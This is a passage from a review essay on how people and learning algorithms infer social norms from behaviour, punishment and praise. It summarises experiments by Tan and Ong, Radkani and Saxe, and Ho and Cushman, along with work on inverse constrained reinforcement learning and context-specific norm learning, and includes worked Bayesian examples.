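In condition A, participants thought both actor and judge much more likely to want the tray returned if the norm existed, which contradicts the joint-effect structure. In condition D, they thought the norm made compliance and enforcement more likely even when the question specified what the person wanted, which contradicts desire mediation. The litter story gave the same pattern, so the direct answers favour the fully connected structure in both stories. They don't establish that norms change desires, because participants may have reasoned that communities make rules about things most members already want.

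The next table gives the correlation between each model's posteriors and the average judgements in condition E. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. The last two rows show models from which Tan and Ong removed either the norm or the desires.

| Model | Tray return | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
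| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In the tray story, the desire-mediation model fit best, although the direct answers had contradicted it, and the fully connected model did no better than the model without a norm. Tan and Ong call this result hard to interpret. They suspect that participants differed too much from one another. If some people think norms work through desires and others do not, their average may match no single structure. Many participants were also nearly certain of the norm before anyone had acted, so their belief could not rise much when someone complied.

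The littering story separated the models better because they differ in how a breach counts as evidence about the norm. Under desire mediation, a pedestrian who drops paper probably wanted to drop it, and that desire explains the act completely. The breach lowers the norm's probability only indirectly, because people are less likely to have such desires where there is a norm. The model's estimate of that probability after the breach was therefore well above participants' estimates. It was also too high when the onlooker stayed silent. In the fully connected model, the breach also counts directly against the norm, since a norm would have restrained even someone who wanted to litter. The joint-effect model has the direct path but not the indirect one, and it overestimated the norm's probability by less than the desire-mediation model but more than the fully connected model.

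Tan and Ong suggest that littering was more revealing because prohibitions tend to conflict with what people want, so their restraining effect is easy to see. This explanation is less convincing because returning a tray is a chore, so that obligation also conflicts with what people want. With only one obligation and one prohibition tested, the difference in results could also come from other differences between returning trays and littering.

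All three full structures correlate at 0.83 or higher in both stories, which is less impressive than it looks. Any reasonable model will raise the norm's probability after compliance or a rebuke and lower it after a breach that nobody objects to, and getting these directions right is enough for a high correlation. Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors, so a model that put every probability exactly 20 points too high would still score 1. Condition E yields only about eight averages per story, too few for the differences between the full models to mean much.

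The experiment supports the claim that people use evidence from several individuals to judge whether a norm exists, since participants' belief responded to both the actor's breach and the judge's rebuke. The norm-only model scored poorly, which suggests that people also take desires into account. The direct answers in conditions A and D support the fully connected structure more strongly than the correlations do. Participants already knew both norms, and Tan and Ong recommend repeating the study in an alien setting where people have no idea what the rules might be.

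### Inferring constraints from rewards passed up

Robotics researchers also have to tell norms from desires when they want a machine to learn safety rules from demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and chooses actions to make the total as large as possible. The reward is analogous to a desire, while a norm corresponds to a constraint, which rules out certain states or actions however much reward they bring.

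The usual approach is to infer constraints that forbid highly rewarding behaviour the expert could have chosen but didn't, as Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) describe in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. To do this, the learner has to know what the expert finds rewarding. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations, so most methods take the reward as known and infer only the constraints.

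Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a probabilistic form that later work builds on. They assume that people mostly choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(route | constraints) = e^R(route) / Z(constraints), or 0 if the route breaks a constraint

R(route) is the total reward along the route. Z is the sum of e^R over all permitted routes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constraint removes routes from this sum, so each remaining route becomes more probable. If the removed routes had a combined probability of p, each demonstration that avoids them multiplies the odds of the constraint by 1/(1 − p). When all routes have the same total reward and everyone complies, this is the calculation Cranefield and colleagues use.

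Scobee and Sastry give all sets of constraints the same prior, so the most probable set is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. Without further limits, that set would forbid everything nobody did. Their algorithm therefore builds up the set one constraint at a time:

1. Calculate how often people would enter each state, take each action or encounter each feature of the environment if only the constraints found so far applied.
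2. Discard every candidate that a demonstration violates.
3. Add the remaining candidate that removes the most probability.
4. Stop when a further constraint would hardly bring the predicted routes closer to the observed ones.

Taking the best candidate each time does not always give the best set, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the chosen set removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

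In a simulated grid of 81 squares, the algorithm recovered most of the true constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any route to the goal would have used that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, it matched the observed routes closely but inferred many constraints that didn't exist.

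Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm identified the obstacle but also wrongly marked three free squares as blocked. The researchers had first learned the reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. This separates desire from constraint well, but it requires a period when the constraint is known to be absent, which a newcomer to a community seldom gets to see.

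These constraints also include more than norms. One of Scobee and Sastry's examples is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. The method doesn't distinguish the legal limit from the mechanical one. It also requires every demonstration to comply, so a single speeding driver would prevent it from inferring the speed limit.

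### How a wrong reward creates a false rule

In the care home example, nurses can reach the kitchen in five steps through the common room or seven along the corridor. A learner assumes that they care only about distance, with a reward of −1 per step. Without a rule, the formula gives a nurse an 88% chance of crossing the room, since e^−5 / (e^−5 + e^−7) = 0.88. The learner then sees five nurses take the corridor.

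Suppose the real reason is that the television in the common room is so loud that passing it is as unpleasant as walking four extra steps. The true reward for crossing the room is then −9, and a nurse with no rule to follow would take the corridor 88% of the time.

| Reward the learner assumes | Chance of taking the corridor without a rule | Change in odds of "never cross the room" after one nurse | After five nurses |
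|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.12 | × 8.4 | × 42,000 |
| Distance and noise | 0.88 | × 1.1 | × 1.9 |

With the wrong reward, the learner becomes almost certain of a rule that does not exist. More data strengthens the error, and ten nurses would multiply the odds by nearly two billion. Pooling works when tastes vary, because somebody who doesn't mind the noise will eventually cross the room, but it doesn't help here because a dislike that everyone shares produces the same behaviour as a norm. Other people's reactions could help, since nurses who merely dislike the noise have little reason to scold a colleague who walks past the television. The judge in Tan and Ong's network provides this kind of evidence, whereas the constraint-learning methods here use only what the demonstrators do.

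### A posterior over constraints

Scobee and Sastry's method returns one set of constraints, with no measure of uncertainty. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate a probability distribution over possible sets. Their method, Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning, samples candidate sets by Markov chain Monte Carlo, as Cranefield and Dhiman's norm learner does. According to Liu and colleagues, each candidate consists of a list of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them. The learner works out how a good decision-maker would behave under each candidate, then uses this to calculate how probable the demonstrations would be.

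This helps the learner interpret the fact that nobody visited a place. If people had no reason to go there anyway, their absence hardly changes the likelihood, and the probability of a ban stays close to the prior. Papadimitriou and colleagues also point out that the learner can use partial routes and suboptimal demonstrations, and can decide which further demonstrations to ask for based on its uncertainty. The method is computationally demanding, and Liu and colleagues note that it works mainly in worlds with a limited number of separate states.

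The distribution covers only uncertainty about constraints. The reward is still assumed to be known, so a Bayesian learner that assumed the wrong reward for the nurses would also be confident of the false rule.

### Simulating the opportunities that experts passed up

Recent methods mostly still assume that rewards are observable. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) makes this assumption, as does *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), which uses the missed-opportunity argument to generate data.

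Zhang and colleagues give their learner only demonstrations that comply with the constraints. From these it learns to predict how a robot moves, then simulates 64 variations on the expert's actions over 24 steps. Some variations earn more than the expert did, counting an estimate of later reward. The researchers prove that if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, any such variation must break a constraint somewhere. The learner uses these higher-earning variations as examples of forbidden behaviour to train a neural network. The training also uses the mathematical conditions for an optimum under constraints, which show where a constraint must be keeping the expert from earning more.

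One test used a simulated four-legged robot that earned more reward for moving faster but had a hidden speed limit. The researchers trained a controller to respect the constraint the method had learned, and the controller broke the true limit in about 3 of every 1,000 steps. With an earlier method, which also had access to data that might contain violations, the figure was 88. Across five simulated robots, violations fell by 35% to 97%.

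Zhang and colleagues also gave the learner an approximate reward, replacing the exact formula with a neural network trained to predict its values. Average violations rose on all five robots, by factors of roughly two to six. On another four-legged robot, with a limit on its joint speeds, violations rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well as its values reduced the violations, but this requires the true formula. The error tested was fairly mild, because the network learned from correct reward values. An observer who overlooks a motive entirely, like the noise in the common room, has a much worse model of what people want.

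### Learning tastes and constraints together

A learner that cannot measure the reward in advance can look for what stays the same when the reward changes. Kim and colleagues do this by using demonstrations of different tasks. A kitchen robot, for example, should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They find that a learner shown only one task tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. Demonstrations of other tasks show more permitted behaviour, so the learner infers a narrower constraint. But it still has to know the reward for each task.

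Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, drop that requirement. Their learner accepts any behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of what safe demonstrators did, and treats all other behaviour as unsafe. It does not infer why people behaved as they did, so it cannot mistake their motives. But as Liu and colleagues point out, such a learner may perform badly on a new task because it avoids harmless options that nobody demonstrated.

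In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) present the closest parallel to Tan and Ong's proposal, a method that learns individual preferences and shared constraints at the same time. They simulated people crossing a small grid of grass, rocks, water and plain ground. One type of walker loves grass, the other loves rocks, and neither may enter water. The learner gets ten routes from each type, shuffled and unlabelled. It repeatedly estimates which type produced each route, updates each type's preferences, and marks unvisited squares as forbidden if doing so makes the whole collection of routes more likely.

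On a grid of 25 squares, the average squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume one kind of demonstrator. But separating the two types of demonstrator explains little of this gain. When Shah and colleagues made their method fit a single set of preferences to everyone, the error over 50 runs was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two sets. Most of the improvement must come from something else, perhaps from learning the preferences rather than fixing them in advance.

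The method also inferred bans on several harmless squares that neither type of walker had visited. Both types disliked water and were also barred from it, and the learner recovered both the dislike and the ban. The test left out the hardest case, in which walkers avoid water only because they dislike it. Adding that case would show whether the learner can tell a dislike from a ban.

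## Learning from punishment and praise when motives are uncertain

A scolding can help a newcomer tell whether people avoid an act because a rule forbids it or because they dislike it, but whether someone scolds also depends on their own motives. A manager who sends an employee home for wearing shorts may be enforcing a dress code, or may already have wanted to get rid of the employee. A punishment is therefore evidence about both the act and the punisher, and what observers conclude about one depends on what they believe about the other.

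Cranefield and colleagues assume a fixed rate of unrelated punishments, and Tan and Ong give their judge a single desire, so neither model includes prejudice, personal gain or a sense of proportion. Unless these motives are taken into account, the evidence on what people learn from punishment looks contradictory. In *Crime Because Punishment* (Bregant, Caruso and Shaw, 2020), four experiments with 890 participants suggested that people treat punishment as a sign that an act is harmful. But *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023) cites a survey of young adults about sharing music files. The more severe the sanctions were, the more unethical file sharing seemed to those who had never done it, and the less unethical it seemed to those who had. Harsh punishment of cheating also failed to increase disapproval among students who distrusted their institution. Radkani and Saxe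 propose that all these people reason in the same way but start from different beliefs.

### The same punishment seen by two observers

In an invented example, the warden of a block of flats fines a tenant for drying laundry on the balcony. Two newcomers see the fine. Before seeing it, each gave a probability of 0.5 that drying laundry there breaks a norm of the building. A fair warden fines people for breaking a norm with probability 0.9 and for innocent acts with probability 0.05. A biased warden is just as likely to fine people for breaking a norm, but fines them for innocent acts with probability 0.7.

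The first newcomer is 90% sure that the warden is fair. For this observer, the probability of a fine for an innocent act is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.115, and Bayes' rule gives

P(wrong | fine) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.115) = 0.89

The second newcomer gives fairness a probability of only 0.1.

| | Trusting observer | Distrustful observer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the warden is fair, before the fine | 0.90 | 0.10 |
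| Probability of a fine if the act is wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of a fine if the act is innocent | 0.115 | 0.635 |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| Belief that the act is wrong, after the fine | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Belief that the warden is fair, after the fine | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Both observers also trust the warden slightly less, because a biased warden hands out more fines. Observers learn from leniency in a similar way. If the warden had seen the laundry and done nothing, the trusting observer's belief that it was wrong would have fallen to 0.10, and the distrustful observer's to 0.22.

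An observer who already knows the rules learns only about the warden. If the trusting newcomer had been certain that balcony laundry was allowed, the fine would have divided the newcomer's odds that the warden was fair by 14, lowering the probability from 0.90 to 0.39.

### From the authority's choice to the observer's beliefs

*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) replaces the two types of warden with motives that vary by degree, and the fine with punishments of different severity. Its approach, inverse planning, assumes that observers have a rough theory of how an authority chooses a response and work backwards from the choice to its causes. The theory only has to describe how observers imagine authorities, even if real authorities choose differently.

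The imagined authority gives each possible response p a utility, which is a score for how desirable its consequences are:

U(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α0 × α_justice × U_justice(p) + α1 × α_self × U_self(p)

Each α with a name is a motive, and α0 and α1 are constants that set the scale.

- U_target is the effect on the person who receives the punishment. It is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative for harsher punishments. Its weight, α_target, runs from −0.5 for an authority that wants to hurt this person to 0.5 for one that wants to protect them, so it measures bias.
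- U_self is what the authority gains or loses by the response, and α_self measures selfishness, from 0 to 1.
- U_justice is highest when the punishment fits the act, and α_justice measures concern for justice, also from 0 to 1.

To judge whether a punishment fits, the observer compares the harm it does with the wrongness of the act, meaning how seriously the act violates the community's norms. With positive constants b and c, the comparison is

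harshness(p) = h0 + b × harm(p) − c × wrongness

If the result is negative, the response is too lenient and U_justice equals the harshness. If the result is positive, the response is too harsh and U_justice is −γ times the harshness, where γ sets how bad excess is compared with leniency.

The observer then draws an inference in four steps:

1. Start with a prior over wrongness, concern for justice, selfishness and bias.
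2. For each combination of these four, calculate the utility of every response the authority could have chosen.
3. Convert the utilities into probabilities of choice, with P(p | wrongness, motives) proportional to e^(β × U(p)). The larger β is, the more reliably the authority picks the best option.
4. Multiply the prior of each combination by the probability of the response the authority actually chose, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

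The observer gets a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to every combination of wrongness and motives. Summing the probabilities of all combinations with the same wrongness gives the observer's belief about how wrong the act is.

Wrongness affects the authority's choice only through U_justice. An authority with no concern for justice would choose the same punishments whatever people had done, so an observer could learn nothing about the act from its choices. Suppose an authority with no bias and nothing to gain can do nothing, punish mildly or punish harshly, causing harm of 0, 0.5 or 1, and that U_justice drops by one for each unit of mismatch between harm and wrongness. If justice has a total weight of 4, the authority punishes harshly with probability 0.87 when the wrongness is 1 and 0.016 when it is 0, so harsh punishment is about 55 times as likely for the serious offence as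 for the harmless act. With a weight of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.25, so it is only about 1.6 times as likely.

Radkani and Saxe's earlier version had no term for self-interest. They tested it with 100 participants and five scenarios, which became the template for the larger experiments.

### Experiments in invented societies

People already have opinions about real offences and real authorities, so Radkani and colleagues made up both. In one scenario, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Some participants read that daxing was harmful or harmless. Others read that Paji cared, or did not particularly care, about justice.

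Participants first rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's bias, selfishness and concern for justice, using seven-point scales with an "I don't know" option. They then repeated these ratings for each of the three responses, imagining that the authority had chosen it. The researchers preregistered the three experiments, publishing their predictions and analysis plans before collecting data. All 1,254 participants were English-speaking adults in the United States.

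| Experiment | Participants | What the scenarios varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 358 | How wrong the act was, or whether the authority cared about justice |
| 2 | 535 | Whether the authority was the offender's ally, competitor or neither, combined with some conditions from experiment 1 |
| 3 | 361 | Whether punishing cost the authority something, benefited it or did neither, combined with a wrong or harmless act |

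In the first experiment, when participants knew nothing about the act but believed that the authority was just, they rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong after a punishment than after no response. Radkani and colleagues write that punishment "failed to communicate wrongness" when the authority was unjust, but their coefficients imply that it still raised ratings by about 0.7 points, roughly half as much. In the 2023 experiment, participants were also much more likely to answer "I don't know" about the act when the authority did not care about justice.

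Participants rated an authority's concern for justice 2.2 points higher when it punished an act they knew to be wrong than when it did nothing. Punishing a harmless act lowered the rating by about 1.5 points. An authority that punished a harmless act also seemed to participants to be biased against the offender, and one that ignored a serious offence seemed biased in the offender's favour.

In the second experiment, participants learned more about the act when the authority went against its presumed loyalties, either by punishing an ally or by letting a competitor off. This effect was clear when the scenario gave no other information and borderline when it described the authority as just. In the third experiment, authorities that acted against their own interests seemed less selfish and more just.

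Radkani and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to five of the six scenarios in the first experiment and predicting the sixth, repeating this for each scenario. They then applied the model to the other two experiments without refitting it. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual changes in belief. The last column shows the better of two simple regressions. One predicts each change from the harm to the offender alone, and the other also uses the authority's own losses and gains.

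| Belief about | Model, experiment 1 | Model, experiments 2 and 3 | Better regression, experiments 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concern for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The low figure for selfishness is expected, because punishing had no cost or benefit for the authority in the first experiment. Predicting new participants in new conditions is a harder test than Tan and Ong's correlations, and success at it is good evidence that beliefs about the act and the authority depend on each other. It is weaker evidence for this particular utility function, because the regressions do not let beliefs about the authority affect what people learn about the act, even though the experiments were designed to produce that effect. A fairer comparison would be with a model that includes such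 interactions but no theory of how authorities choose. The correlations also use averages across participants, so they cannot establish that individuals reason in this way.

The model does not capture two patterns in participants' judgements. Participants thought unjust punishers were more selfish, regardless of what the punishers stood to gain. They also thought authorities who acted against their own interests were more just, whether or not the punishment fitted the act. People seem to see selfishness and injustice as related faults, whereas the model treats them as separate motives.

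### When the same punishments leave people divided

Repeated punishment can fail to produce the agreement about rules that authorities usually hope for, as the warden example shows. Two tenants both start with a belief of 0.5 that the warden is fair, but one gives a probability of 0.95 that balcony laundry is wrong and the other 0.05. After four fines for laundry, these probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.22, while their beliefs that the warden is fair are now 0.50 and 0.11. The tenants have moved a little closer on laundry but now disagree about the warden.

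Radkani and colleagues tested this in a fourth experiment with 165 new participants, who read about an authority that harshly punished daxing on four consecutive days. One group had read that daxing was wrong and another that it was harmless. A third group knew nothing about daxing but had read that the authority was just.

The first and third groups ended up in agreement, with average ratings 0.05 points apart on wrongness and 0.3 points apart on the authority's concern for justice. The first and second groups stayed 2 points apart on wrongness and ended up 1.7 points apart on the authority's concern for justice, although neither had been told anything about its motives. No group came to see daxing as more acceptable after the punishments. The participants read the story alone, whereas people in a real community would talk to one another, which could narrow or widen the gap between groups.

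Lasting attitudes can have the same effect as the information in these stories. In the first experiment, participants completed a standard questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, which measures deference to authority and the wish to punish people who break norms. Those who scored higher rated the authority as more just and the act as more wrong before they saw any response. These differences remained after a harsh punishment for a somewhat wrong act. In simulations, the model predicted that the differences would persist or grow after four more punishments, which the participants did not see.

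In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe advises authorities to show that a punishment is proportionate and comes from concern for the offender's long-term good. She adds that this may not be enough if people already firmly believe otherwise.

### Punishing with an audience in mind

An authority that knows people will judge its motives may change its behaviour to influence them. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, modelled this side of the problem first. Their punisher weighs the effects of each action on themselves, the offender and society, then adds a term for reputation:

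U_total(a) = U(a) + α_reputation × P(desired impression | a)

The punisher estimates the probability of making the desired impression by imagining an observer who infers motives from the action. The model predicts that someone who wants to look unselfish will punish more readily as the sacrifice required increases, because the sacrifice is evidence of good motives, and less readily when offered a small reward for punishing.

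Three earlier sets of experiments fit this account. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani gave people 50 cents, some of which they could spend on punishing a stranger who had divided money unfairly. Participants punished more often, and paid more to do it, when someone who would be their partner in a later game was watching. Jordan and Rand found that observed participants punished less if they had already had a chance to show generosity by helping someone. In Rai's experiments, a small payment for punishing made people less willing to punish, while a very large one restored their willingness. The modellers chose the model's settings by hand to reproduce these patterns, so the match shows that the explanation is possible, not that it predicts behaviour well.

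The rate of punishment a newcomer sees may therefore depend on who is present. If members want to impress the newcomer, they may punish acts they would let pass among themselves. A learner that assumed the same rate on other occasions would then overestimate how strongly a lack of punishment shows that an act is allowed.

### Sanctions as incentives or as messages

A learner can treat a fine as a price that makes an act less attractive, or as a message that the act is wrong. When nobody is around to collect the fine, someone who has only learned the price has no reason to comply, but someone who has learned and accepted the norm still does.

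If punishment works as a message, it should not need to hurt. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in four experiments in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. In the first, people expected harmless punishments that clearly communicated disapproval to be as effective as harmful ones. In the second, they preferred the harmless kind in some situations. In the third, they readily looked for the message in a punishment and worked out what it was. In the fourth, they expected offenders to learn more when the message was easier to infer. These results concern what people expect of punishment, so they leave open whether offenders change their behaviour as much after a harmless punishment as after a painful one.

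Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, looked at the teacher's side and found a way to tell the two uses apart. They compared two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner wants as much positive feedback as possible, so it values an action by the feedback it expects now and later:

value = feedback now + d × feedback at the next step + d² × feedback at the step after, and so on

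Here d is a number from 0 to 1 that gives less weight to later feedback, and the learner assumes that it will act as profitably as it can from then on. An action-signalling learner instead uses feedback to infer what the teacher wants:

P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(target behaviour) × P(feedback | actions, target behaviour)

The target behaviour is the complete set of actions the teacher is trying to teach. The last term is the product of the probabilities of each piece of feedback. In the simplest version, the learner expects a reward for actions in the target behaviour and a punishment for any others.

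Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step towards the house. The action-signalling dog infers that it should go to the house, but the reward-maximising dog discovers that it can walk back a few steps and earn the same biscuits again, so it never goes in. If a biscuit is worth 1 and the scolding for a backward step is worth −0.5, each step back and forward again yields a net reward of 0.5. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. A teacher who thought of feedback as an incentive would avoid creating such a cycle.

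In the first experiment, participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path across a grid of nine tiles to a house without entering the garden. They saw each possible step separately and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Of the 39 participants in the analysis, 36 created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps that earned the dog a net reward. The largest loop, which went up the path and back through the garden, earned an average total of 1.2, where treats counted as 1 and a shock as −1. The results were almost the same when a new group of 80 could give only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, or only praise and scolding.

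Two further experiments used a single dog that gradually improved. Participants rewarded the correct steps less as the dog improved, but never stopped rewarding them. The large loop still yielded a net reward after two perfect days, but after seven its average total reward was no longer distinguishable from zero. The second result is weaker evidence for the message view, because a teacher phasing out an incentive might also reduce rewards this way.

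The clearest evidence comes from three experiments in which 540 participants trained programs that learned from their feedback. Some programs maximised reward, while others, called action-signalling programs, used the feedback to infer the target behaviour. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but had much more success teaching the action-signalling programs to go into the house. The reward-maximising programs often walked back and forth collecting praise. Simulated teachers who rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes taught the task to all the reward-maximising programs. But human teachers did not reduce their rewards when a learner began to exploit them, whether it appeared as a dog or as a four-year-old boy.

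### What a learner can get from praise

A learner that treats praise only as a reward therefore risks repeating a praised step instead of finishing the task. Participants in these experiments also gave less praise as the dog improved, from which such a learner would wrongly conclude that the behaviour had become less worthwhile. A learner that treats praise as a message could conclude that the teacher now expects the behaviour.

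The meaning of praise or criticism can also depend on what the teacher knows. Ho and colleagues cite experiments by Meyer in which people took praise as a good sign about their ability when the teacher did not know how able they were. When the teacher did know, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because people rarely praise a capable person for an easy task.

Even when praise is meant as a message, it can mean different things. In the first dog experiment, 15 participants rewarded steps in the right direction and punished all other steps. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. The first group used praise to mean "this is what you should do", and the second used it to mean "this is allowed". A newcomer who cannot tell these uses apart may mistake a permission for an obligation.

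People also praise acts that go beyond what is required. Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro (2024), in *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*, found that participants thought such acts deserved more praise than dutiful ones. In four of their six studies, participants inferred that moral behaviour was less common when they learned that people praised it. Praise can therefore be evidence against a descriptive norm, even though it shows approval.

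Praise can also be evidence against an obligation. Suppose a new employee sees a colleague praised for staying late to help someone. Helping might be required, optional but admired, or a matter of indifference, and the newcomer gives each possibility a probability of one third. People seldom praise others for doing their duty, so suppose the probabilities of praise in the three cases are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.05. After the praise, the probability that helping is required falls from 0.33 to 0.13, while the probability that it is optional but admired rises to 0.80. A reprimand for refusing to help would have the opposite effect. If the probabilities of a reprimand in the three cases are 0.4, 0.02 and 0.01, seeing one instead of the praise would raise the probability that helping is required from 0.33 to 0.93.

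Mulder (2008), in *The difference between punishments and rewards in fostering moral concerns*, draws the same distinction, arguing that punishments communicate an obligatory rule and rewards a voluntary one. In her first experiment, the concept of punishment increased cooperation when individual and group interests conflicted, but the concept of reward did not. In the second, participants disapproved more of someone who failed to comply when noncompliance carried a punishment than when compliance carried a reward. A learner that treats praise and scolding as the same signal with opposite signs would miss this difference.

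Researchers know less about praise than about blame. *A Theory of Moral Praise* (Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro, 2020) notes that the literature on blame is large while work on praise was scarce until recently, and argues that praise is not simply the positive counterpart of blame. In 2024, *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* still called praise relatively understudied in moral psychology. The experiments by Radkani and colleagues did not test praise, because the authorities in them could only punish or do nothing. People can also have ulterior motives for praise, such as flattery or loyalty to a friend. The same kind of inference should apply, so that praise from a rival counts for more than praise from a friend. But it would need a different account of what makes praise fitting, because proportion to wrongness cannot explain why people praise someone for doing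 a favour but not for doing a duty.

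## Learning which norms apply in which setting

People who hear a librarian hush a visitor learn something about how to behave in libraries, but they would be wrong to apply it in a restaurant. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) studied people's judgements about different settings and wrote a program that learns from them (*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*). A companion paper by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, tested what happens when the program's setting is uncertain.

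### What people allow in eight everyday scenes

In the first experiment, 100 Mechanical Turk participants each saw four of eight pictures of scenes such as a library, a boardroom, a jogging path and a cave. They had 60 seconds per picture to type actions. Some listed what people are "allowed" to do there, others what they are "not allowed" to do, and others what they are "supposed" to do. If these groups were equal in size, only about 17 people listed permitted actions for each scene.

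Sarathy and colleagues asked people to name actions that are permitted in different scenes. For the library, 84% mentioned reading and 68% studying. For the jogging path, 87% mentioned walking and 87% running. Of the seven permitted actions mentioned most often for each scene, 56 in all, only 5 appeared in more than one scene.

That figure overstates how specific permissions are to a setting, because people tend to answer the question with activities the place is meant for. Hardly anyone would think of tying a shoelace, though that is fine in a library and almost everywhere else.

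The second experiment is a better test. Another 360 participants saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each, again as permitted, forbidden or expected. Seven actions were "local", from the scene's own list, and seven were "imported" from other scenes' lists. The library's imported actions included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and talking (from the restaurant). Participants accepted local actions as permitted 97.2% of the time and imported ones 66.1%. The rate for imported actions was 43% in the library and 75% on the jogging path.

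An action that is fine in one place is quite likely to be fine in another, but a learner who assumed it always was would be wrong about a third of the time. The researchers mention that people agreed less about prohibitions, and they left those for a separate study. Their learning program deals only with permissions.

### A norm with a lower and an upper bound

Sarathy and colleagues write a norm in the form "in context C, action A is obligatory, forbidden or permitted" and give it an interval between 0 and 1. In their example, an imaginary library visitor assigns [0.9, 1] to "in the library, yelling is forbidden" and [0.3, 0.6] to "in the library, talking is forbidden". The middle of the interval is the visitor's estimate, and the width is meant to show how much evidence is missing.

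The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability. A learner divides one unit of belief, called mass, among sets of possible answers. If the answers are "permitted" and "not permitted", the learner can put mass on either one, or on the two together to represent not knowing which is correct.

Suppose a stranger remarks that walking around is permitted here, and the learner thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the stranger knows the place. The learner puts 0.6 on "permitted" and leaves the other 0.4 on the pair. None of it goes to "not permitted", because a remark from someone who doesn't know the place is no evidence against walking. Two numbers then describe the learner's position:

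- Belief, Bel(A), is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside A. Here Bel(permitted) = 0.6.
- Plausibility, Pl(A), is 1 − Bel(not A), the mass that does not contradict A. Here Pl(permitted) = 1 − 0 = 1.

The interval from belief to plausibility is [0.6, 1]. A learner who knows nothing has the interval [0, 1]. If the pair has no mass, belief and plausibility are equal and behave like an ordinary probability.

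### Learning from one answer sheet at a time

The program learns from the judgements in the second experiment. Each participant's yes-or-no answers about a scene form one answer sheet, and the program goes through the sheets one by one:

1. Start every norm for this context at [0, 1].
2. Take the next answer sheet, d.
3. For each norm N, calculate the belief and plausibility of N given d.
4. Move the old interval part of the way towards these values.
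5. Return to step 2 until there are no sheets left.

Step 4 is a weighted average, in which p1 is the weight of what the program has already learned, p2 is the weight of the new sheet, and the two add up to 1:

new Bel(N) = p1 × old Bel(N) + p2 × Bel(N | d)

new Pl(N) = p1 × old Pl(N) + p2 × Pl(N | d)

The conditional terms come from Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, a paper first presented in 1990:

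Bel(N | d) = Bel(N and d) / [Bel(N and d) + Pl(d and not N)]

Pl(N | d) = Pl(N and d) / [Pl(N and d) + Bel(d and not N)]

These are the lowest and highest conditional probabilities compatible with the learner's bounds. Fagin and Halpern use an old puzzle to show why they prefer these formulas to Dempster's. One of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be pardoned at random. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer names b. The probability that a will be pardoned depends on how likely the jailer is to name b when either name would be true, and it can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The formulas above give exactly this range, whereas Dempster's gives only 1/2, as if the jailer were certain to name b whenever possible.

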